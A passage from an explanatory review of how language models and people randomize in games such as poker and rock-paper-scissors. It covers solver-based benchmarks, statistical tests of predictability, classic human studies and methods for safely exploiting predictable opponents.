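Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish mistakes in expected value, where a player takes an action that earns less than another, from mistakes in frequency, where a player takes a suitable action too often or too rarely. Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, the benchmark detects only mistakes in expected value. These include folding a hand the model should have called with, often because it misread its cards or misjudged the opponent's range. GPT-5.3's revealing raises reduced its expected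 winnings only with hands for which calling would have earned more.

The prompt also gave the models little reason to mix, since their sole stated objective was to maximize expected value against a program approximating an equilibrium. If they assumed this program would not adapt, choosing one good action every time was a reasonable way to follow the instruction. The professionals who played Libratus, by contrast, spent their evenings looking for patterns they could exploit.

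In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of loss for the same strategies. They trained small decision trees to imitate a solver in two simplified endgames and had them play the last betting round. In the smaller endgame, one type of tree lost 7.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a fixed equilibrium opponent, but its exploitability was 17.2. In the larger endgame, the two figures were 55.0 and 133.0. These trees mix their actions with probabilities close to the solver's. The gap between the two losses can be much wider for a player who does not mix, such as the bettor who always bluffs.

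PokerBench, a 2025 test made from 11,000 solved poker situations, also does not measure mixing. Wang and colleagues point out that the test scores models on whether they pick the solver's main action or exact bet size, not on how often the solver takes other actions. If the solver bets 60 percent of the time and checks 40 percent, a model that always bets gets full marks. GPT-4 chose correctly in 53.55 percent of cases before any training on the task.

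### Expert rules without a solver

Ordinary software doesn't misread cards, so it can prevent some of the models' mistakes. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts a rule-based program between the game and the language model. The program classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then takes advice for that situation from a library written by experienced players, adds it to the prompt, and lists the actions the program rates as reasonable. The model chooses one, and the program checks that it is legal.

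The list depends mainly on two budgets, one for betting and one for calling. A player has "top pair" when one of her cards matches the highest shared card. In an ordinary pot, for example, top pair with the best possible side card starts with a betting budget of 3. A bet of three quarters of the pot uses about 1, so the player can make about three such bets. The budget is smaller when the shared cards make a flush or straight possible.

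Li and colleagues tested each version of the method against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands. The results below are converted to bb/100, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
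| Rules alone, with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

PokerSkill cut the models' losses by about half or more, although the result for Opus 4.7 is too uncertain to show an improvement. The Opus 4.6 result with an ordinary prompt comes from Provost and colleagues' earlier match.

The last row is an ablation, in which Li and colleagues removed the language model and always played the first action on the program's list. Without a language model, the program did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Adding GPT-5.5 to the program clearly helped, but the gains from adding either Claude model could be due to chance.

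The ablation also illustrates the problem with the benchmark. A program that always plays the first listed action makes no random choices, so anyone with its code could work out what it would do with each hand. Yet it lost 13.2 bb/100, less than the 19.4 that Slumbot lost in a separate match. Its hidden cards might still protect it against a real opponent, but its score does not measure how well.

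Li and colleagues did not remove the other parts one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading the cards correctly, from the advice, or from limiting the choice of actions. In the one full hand they print, GPT-5.5 had very little to decide. It held the 5 and 4 of clubs and had a good chance of making a straight, but the program listed only a small bet after the first three shared cards and only a check after the fourth.

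GPT-5.5 had not completed its straight by the last round, when the program offered it a large bluff, a small bet or a check. It chose the large bluff, betting 21 big blinds into a pot of 28, and explained that checking would almost always lose. This is true of every hopeless hand, so a player who always followed this reasoning would bluff with all of them. According to the formula from Basic Endgame, only three in ten of its bets at this size should be bluffs.

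The prompt's advice about frequency was also inconsistent. One line correctly recommended two strong hands for every bluff when the bet equals the pot. Another gave the share of bluffs as the bet divided by the pot plus the bet, which would be one half for the same bet, but that formula gives the ratio of bluffs to strong hands. Even with the right figure, a model has to decide whether to bluff in a given hand. Everything in PokerSkill except the model's reply is deterministic, so any mixing depends on how the model's replies vary.

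Li and colleagues call the method solver-free because no solver runs during play. However, the players who wrote the rules had studied solver strategies for years, and the advice for the first betting round includes equilibrium frequencies.

### Teaching a model the solver's mix

Language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, but human writing is a poor source of mixed strategies. The record of a hand shows the action the player took but not the probabilities of the other actions. Forum posts and coaching examples usually defend one decision in one memorable hand and seldom explain how often to take each action across all the hands a player could hold.

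Wang and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on discussions from Two Plus Two, a long-running poker forum. The model learned to use terms such as "range" and "bluff" fluently, but it still tended to explain a mixed decision with a story about a single hand. They describe this as a pilot study and give no scores.

They then collected a commercial solver's probabilities for more than 250 million decisions and used them to train a decision tree. At each branching point, the tree uses up to five numbers, such as the hand's chance of winning, to divide the probability among its branches. Every branch ends in a single action. If the branches ending in a bet together receive 60 percent of the probability, the tree bets 60 percent of the time.

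To explain a decision to a language model, the researchers' software looks for other hands with the same shared cards and betting but a clearly different solver mix. It finds where the tree sends the hands down different branches and writes a short rule about the numbers that separate them. The model gets this rule and must state the solver's probabilities for a new hand. No example hand may have a mix close to the right answer, so the model can't simply copy one.

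In one example, a player with the ten of diamonds and nine of clubs faces a raise when the shared cards are an 8, a 6 and a 5. The solver calls 63 percent of the time, raises 37 percent and never folds. GPT-5.5's first answer was to fold 88 percent of the time. After it was given the rule, its answer was to call 59 percent of the time, raise 41 percent and never fold.

The researchers scored each answer by the difference between the model's probability and the solver's, averaged over the available actions. They tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on about 100 hands each.

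| Information in the prompt | Average distance from the solver's mix |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, with numerical summaries from the solver | 0.256 |
| The same, with the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same, with a rule comparing it to other hands | 0.100 |

With three possible actions, a distance of 0.211 means that about 32 percent of the probability is on the wrong actions, and a distance of 0.100 means that 15 percent is. Giving the models only the raw numbers made their answers worse, so they needed help interpreting them.

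Much of the improvement came from the models identifying the solver's most likely action more often, in 76 percent of cases with the rule and 57 percent without it. When a model had already found that action without the rule, the rule reduced the distance only from 0.119 to 0.101. The averages exclude replies that the software could not read. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting gave only 15 readable answers with the rule, and GPT-5.5 at its high setting gave 29. These two had the lowest distances of the eight, but their scores are especially uncertain because they are based on so few answers.

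This evidence and the two poker benchmarks are not fully independent. Philippe Beardsell of GTO Wizard is an author of both *GTO Wizard Benchmark* and *Solver-Guided Reasoning*, and two of PokerSkill's three authors also worked on *Solver-Guided Reasoning*.

The models in this experiment stated probabilities but never had to pick an action at random using them. Software could do that step, but the method isn't yet usable in a live game because the rules depend on numbers that a solver calculates for the current situation. A player with a solver running could take the probabilities directly from it.

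## Testing whether a player can be predicted and what an opponent gains

GTO Wizard AI never adjusts to its opponents, so a match against it can't show whether a player is predictable. A tester has to examine the player's choices directly. She can check whether each action comes up as often as it should, whether each choice is independent of earlier ones, whether a program trained on past play can predict the next move, and how much an opponent would win by using those predictions.

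### Counting the actions

Suppose a player should choose Top half the time but does so in 60 of 100 rounds. A binomial test gives a 5.7 percent probability that 100 flips of a fair coin would produce a number of heads at least that far from 50. This is just above the conventional cutoff of 5 percent, so 100 rounds are not enough to show that she favors Top.

The number of choices a tester needs depends on how far the player's true share, p₁, is from the correct one, p₀. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is about

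$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

| True share, when the correct share is 50% | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 47 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open-weight model for each role and prize multiplier. This sample gave about an 88 percent chance of detecting a departure of five percentage points from 50 percent, after allowing for six tests. Foster collected only 360 replies from each commercial model. With the randomizer available and k at 8, Haiku played Top 55 percent of the time, which the test could not distinguish from 50 percent. Foster notes that passing the test does not prove that a player is at equilibrium.

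A binomial test on pooled replies can also miss a complete failure to mix. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning, with k at 4 and a $100 base prize, it played Top in all 240 replies when the prompt listed Top first and in none of the 240 replies when the prompt listed it second.

A chi-square test can compare the 12 versions of the prompt. The tester squares each count's difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Each version had 40 replies, so a player with the same even mix throughout should average 20 Tops and 20 Bottoms per version. Such a player's total would exceed 19.7 only 5 percent of the time, and Gemma 4's total is 480. For the immediate answers with k at 4 or 8, Foster could reject the hypothesis of a common probability in 35 of 36 comparisons.

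However, a model that always plays Top passes this test, because its share is the same in every version. A tester therefore needs to swap the labels and order of the actions, then compare each version's share with the others and with the correct probability.

The chi-square formula also works for more than two actions. If a player chooses Rock 45 times, Paper 30 times and Scissors 25 times in 100 rounds, the total is 6.5. A player who mixed evenly would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time, so this player narrowly fails the test.

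Poker situations rarely repeat, so testers have to group similar ones. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, groups decisions by betting round and position at the table. In each group with at least ten decisions, the mixing score is one minus the share of the most common action. A model that always folds scores 0, and one that splits evenly between two actions scores 0.5. Equilibrium strategies typically score between 0.35 and 0.55. But because each group contains all kinds of hands, a player who always raises with the better half of her hands and folds the rest also scores 0.5 without ever choosing at random.

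All these tests assume the tester decides in advance how many choices to collect. An opponent who repeats a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every round will eventually flag even a perfect randomizer. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this with a running score. After each action, the observer multiplies the score by the action's probability under a suspected mix, divided by its probability under the correct one.

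In one of the paper's games, the correct probabilities for the two actions are 5/7 and 2/7, and the observer suspects the player of using 17/20 and 3/20. The first action multiplies the score by 1.19 and the second by 0.525. If the player keeps to the correct mix, the score averages 1 and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If she uses the suspected mix, the score takes about 60 rounds on average to reach 20. An observer who suspects no particular mix can average the multiplier over several possible mixes.

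*Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies repeated games in which each player should follow a known mix of actions, but the others see only the actions she takes. They cannot be certain that she has deviated unless she takes an action that the mix excludes. Once the statistical evidence is strong enough, all the players switch permanently to punishing her, so a false alarm can do lasting harm.

### Looking for patterns over time

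A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but a tester can detect the pattern by counting how often she switches. If draws are independent, the probability that two consecutive actions differ is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each action, which is 1/2 for a fair coin and 2/3 for an even mix of rock, paper and scissors.

The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test turns this idea into a formal test. A run is an unbroken string of the same action. For a random sequence with n₁ heads and n₂ tails, n in total, the mean and variance of the number of runs are

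$$\mu=1+\frac{2n_1n_2}{n},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2n_1n_2(2n_1n_2-n)}{n^2(n-1)}$$

A random sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails has 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Strict alternation gives 100 runs, and 50 heads followed by 50 tails gives 2. Both are almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

A player who fills quotas may need a different test, one that measures how much her totals vary between sequences. The number of heads in ten fair coin flips has a standard deviation of about 1.6. At a stated probability of 50 percent, the commercial models' totals in Foster's ten-decision sequences varied only a fifth to a third as much as random totals would.

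In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) combined a chi-square test with a version of the runs test for more than two actions. He applied it to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and concluded that 305, or 61 percent, were choosing evenly and independently. The test would wrongly reject at most about 25 of 500 perfect randomizers, so the 195 rejections are good evidence that many people do not randomize properly.

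The result is less certain for the 305 who passed, because a test like this can miss players who favor one move. By a standard approximation, its frequency part would detect a player whose true mix is 45, 30 and 25 percent only about a quarter of the time in 50 rounds.

A player's moves may also depend on the opponent's. For example, a program might always play the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. Anyone who knows this rule can beat the program every round. But against a random opponent, the program's moves are evenly distributed and independent of each other, so they pass both parts of Ganzfried's test.

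*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) classifies moves in a way that would expose this program. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament among six language models, the researchers recorded whether each player repeated its last move, upgraded to the move that beats it, or downgraded to the move that loses to it, and grouped these choices by whether the player had just won, lost or tied. A player that randomizes evenly makes each choice a third of the time after every result. This program always repeats after a win, upgrades after a tie and downgrades after a loss.

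No set of tests can rule out every pattern. A program that takes its moves from the digits of pi would probably pass all the tests, but an opponent who recognized the digits could predict the rest of the match.

### How well people randomize

In 1987, Barry O'Neill published an experiment that used a card game to test whether people play equilibrium mixes. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers, or if neither does and their cards differ. Otherwise the second player wins. In equilibrium, each plays the joker 40 percent of the time and each other card 20 percent, and the first player wins 40 percent of the rounds.

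The combined totals for O'Neill's subjects came close to these figures. In 1990, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalyzed the data and found that many individual players departed from the equilibrium mix and let earlier rounds influence their choices. Foster describes this as a common result in laboratory games, where the totals look right even though individual players' choices do not. Gemma 4 showed a similar pattern, since its total looked right but its answers to each prompt did not.

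Foster cites research in which professional athletes come closer to equilibrium. Nobody knows the exact payoffs of a tennis serve, so Mark Walker and John Wooders used the indifference condition in their 2001 study of major tournaments. If a server mixes correctly between left and right, serves in both directions should win points equally often. The win rates fit this prediction well, but the servers changed direction too often to be choosing each direction independently.

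Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied more than 1,400 penalty kicks in professional soccer in 2003. Most kickers are stronger to one side of the goal. The table shows how often they scored.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The indifference condition implies that kickers should choose their weaker side 39 percent of the time and that goalkeepers should go there 42 percent of the time. The actual figures were 40 and 42 percent. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones. Choosing independently of past choices may be easier for a kicker, who often waits weeks between penalties, than for a tennis player, who serves again within a minute.

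### Machines that guess the next move

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in people's choices. It won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds. His colleague Claude Shannon then built a simpler machine. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed sides between them. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

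Darse Billings ran two rock-paper-scissors contests for computer programs in the early 2000s, which Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In each 1,000-round match, the programs could see all the earlier moves. Billings told the entrants that some programs would be deliberately weak. This gave entrants a reason to look for patterns instead of playing at random.

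Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first contest. It predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, such as finding the opponent's most common move or the last time the recent sequence of moves occurred. It then allows for an opponent who is thinking ahead. If a method predicts Rock, Iocaine Powder could play Paper. But an opponent expecting Paper would play Scissors, so it could play Rock instead. An opponent expecting Rock would play Paper, so it could play Scissors. An opponent expecting Scissors would play Rock, which leads back to Paper.

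Iocaine Powder gets three more options by calculating what an opponent would predict by applying the same method to Iocaine Powder's moves. It tracks how well each option would have done so far and uses the most successful. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second contest by adding better ways to search the history.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how predictable the contest programs were by training a neural network on each one to guess its next move from the last 20 rounds. A random guess would be right a third of the time. For the programs that people had entered, the networks were right between 48 and 94 percent of the time.

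The researchers also trained a single network on games among 30 programs. It was right 69 percent of the time in games among those 30 and 56 percent of the time in games among the other programs, which it had never seen. A player with common habits can therefore be predictable even to a new opponent.

### What an opponent can earn

The value of a prediction depends on the payoffs. Against a player who chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent, always playing Paper wins 45 percent of the rounds and loses 25 percent, for an average gain of 0.20 points per round. Always playing Rock loses an average of 0.05 points, and always playing Scissors loses 0.15. An opponent who can also predict individual moves could earn up to one point per round.

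Such gains are easy to overestimate. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average. Someone who picked that side after the tosses and calculated the result of betting a penny on it each time, at even odds, would find an average profit of about a quarter of a penny per toss, even though betting on a fair coin at those odds earns nothing on average.

Foster avoided this error by randomly splitting the replies to each version of a prompt in half, then using one half to find the opponent's best single action and the other to measure what that action earned. The table gives the average gain over both roles and all the prizes, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

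| Model | Without a randomizer | With a randomizer available |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |

Even when the models had a randomizer available, an opponent could gain about 4 to 14 percent against four of the six. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero, but this does not prove that they are safe. Foster also estimated the gain for an opponent who knew each model's exact probabilities, and could not rule out gains of up to 14.3 percent against Haiku and 18.5 percent against Luna.

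An opponent can gain more from a less predictable model than from a fully predictable one. Without a randomizer, Gemini always played Right as Column when k was 4 or 8. An opponent who knew this would always play Bottom and earn 2 points. When k is 8, that is only 7 percent more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Nemotron usually took the first action listed, which was often Left. An opponent who expects Left can play Top and earn 8 points.

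Foster's imaginary opponent learns from only five choices per version of the prompt for the commercial models and 20 for the others, whereas West and Potts's program read the models' probabilities directly. The opponent can't exploit patterns over time, because every decision began a new conversation. Foster designed this analysis after reading the replies.

If many people delegate decisions to the same model, an opponent might learn from one copy how to beat another. With a randomizer available and k = 8, two copies of Gemma 4 playing Row chose the same action 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two equilibrium players. Foster leaves open whether such patterns carry over to other settings and whether real opponents would learn to exploit them.

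### Playing safe or exploiting mistakes

A player who notices an opponent's weakness has to decide whether to exploit it. Equilibrium play is safe, but it may win much less than exploiting the weakness would. Lanctot and colleagues measured both winnings and vulnerability using 43 programs: 25 contest entries, including Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, and 18 supplied by the organizer. Their benchmark score is a player's average result in a 1,000-round match minus its largest average loss to any one of the 43.

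| Player | Average result | Largest average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Even random mix | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always Rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Random play has a true exploitability of zero. Most of its measured 9.3 comes from taking the largest of many averages that still contain some luck. R-NaD, a learning method that aims for equilibrium, did about as well as random play, in that it was hard to exploit but won almost nothing.

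The largest losses in the table may understate how much a player could lose, because the player could have a weakness that none of the 43 programs exploits. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each program, the programs' average measured exploitability rose from 316 to 420 points.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, did better than all but three of the old programs, although nobody had trained it for the game. A version with 400 million parameters did much worse, scoring −212.9. The researchers gave the model the moves so far, took the move it rated most likely for the opponent, and always played whatever beats that move. An opponent with a copy of the model could therefore have won every round. Language models can be good at finding other players' patterns and still be easy to predict.

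PopRL is a neural network that Lanctot and colleagues trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against another copy of itself, which learned to attack its weaknesses. It nearly matched Iocaine Powder, but it was tested against the same programs it had trained against. A simpler network scored about 220 points after training against all of them, but only 120 to 130 against programs left out of its training.

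### Exploiting an opponent within a limit

PopRL's training follows an idea from poker called restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes. The player first builds a model of how her opponent plays. She then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow that model with probability p and can otherwise play however he likes. She gets an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. For values in between, her strategy earns as much as possible against the model without risking more than a certain loss.

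Take the opponent who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors 45, 30 and 25 percent of the time. The player's mix earns g against that model and could lose L against the worst possible reply, so she chooses the mix with the largest value of

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,L$$

| p | Her mix of Rock, Paper, Scissors | Earned per round if the model is right | Worst possible loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 74% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
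| 74% to 89% | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.117 | 0.333 |
| Above 89% | 0, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

The possible gains are small compared with the losses, so she should keep to the even mix unless she trusts the model a great deal.

Some methods are stricter and never let the player's expected result fall below the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes how Ganzfried and Sandholm achieved this using what they call gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected result even against equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, for example, calling a bet with the 1 loses one more chip than folding. After an opponent gives up that chip, the player can risk the same amount to exploit him and still expect to do no worse than the value overall. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because every move breaks even against a player who chooses all three moves with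 equal probability, so any attempt to exploit an opponent risks an expected result below the value.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly. Against an opponent who called far too often, the restricted response with p set to one half gained 46 percent as much as the best response and was only 6 percent as exploitable.

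Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and watches for actions that the opponent clearly takes too often or too rarely. It then calculates a restricted response and the most that any opponent could win against it. If that amount is above a set limit, in this case 0.15 chips per hand, the program rejects the response. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may miss a chance to win more, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

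Against 24 weak opponents, the program earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's exact strategy. A simpler method played the best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It earned slightly more, at 0.227, but was at one point exploitable for 2.04 chips per hand. Li and Huang also tested opponents who adapted. Against one that always played a best response, the program's expected loss never exceeded 0.063 chips in any hand. Without the limit, it lost an average of 1.79 per hand.

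A program is slow to find an opponent's mistakes when it monitors many actions at once and tries to avoid false alarms. A single test planned in advance would need about 30 choices to detect that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, while Li and Huang's program needs around 1,000. Against 12 opponents who made small mistakes throughout their play, the program started exploiting only one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

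A player may also have to depart from equilibrium to learn how an opponent responds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the limit on expected loss to every strategy the player uses, including those used to gather information. Li and Huang calculate the exact worst case, but nobody can do this in full-size poker, where a program would need an estimate or a proven bound.

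### People and language models against the same programs

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, compared how well people and language models exploit predictable opponents. It used existing data from 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Four language models then played 20 games against each program, with instructions based on those given to people. Players gained three points for a win and lost one for a loss, so the equilibrium was still to choose each move with equal probability.

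Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves, predicted the next move, and played the one that would beat it. The instructions told people that the programs' strategies were fixed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed rules. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these programs. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, won less often as the games went on, perhaps because it had trouble using a long history. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a 2024 study of ten-round games, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 still did worse than people.

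The researchers then looked for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score. The score was the average probability a program gave to the moves the player made, so random guessing would score 0.333. According to *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the study, the best short program for Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.507. The program developed for people scored 0.476 on the same moves after the researchers adjusted its settings, so people and Gemini differed modestly.

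The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also used the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why these models won more, but they caution that a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. The researchers all worked for Google during the study, and two of the four models are Google's.

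The best response to a fixed rule is itself a fixed rule, so being predictable was not a mistake against the programs with fixed rules. It was riskier against the programs that searched for patterns, and both people and models generally won less often against those. None of the short programs that AlphaEvolve found for people or models accounted for an opponent trying to predict them in return.
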